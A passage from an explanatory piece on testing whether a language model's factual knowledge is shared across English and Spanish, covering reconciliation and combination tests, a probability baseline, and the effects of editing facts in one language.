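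A model that chose Buenos Aires in both languages would pass the reconciliation test, since unified knowledge can contain a mistake. But the researchers would have to swap the order of the two answers to check that the model wasn't always choosing the first.

The combination test also needs a baseline. Suppose that, when asked in English, the model recalls Stiglitz's university 30% of the time and the fact about La Plata 90% of the time. If the two are independent and the model has no trouble combining them, it should answer the combined question correctly about 27% of the time. Its recall in English would be enough to explain a score near 27%. A much higher score would suggest that it had used what it learned in Spanish to answer an English question, and a much lower one would suggest that it had trouble combining the facts.

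The results might not agree. A model could recall the fact after a Spanish hint but keep giving the old answer in English after a Spanish edit. That might mean it has two connected records, or one record that the edit missed. The results could also differ for another fact about Stiglitz, such as a date. The small model in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* carried every year from one language to the other but not every city, so some of a model's knowledge may be unified and some not.
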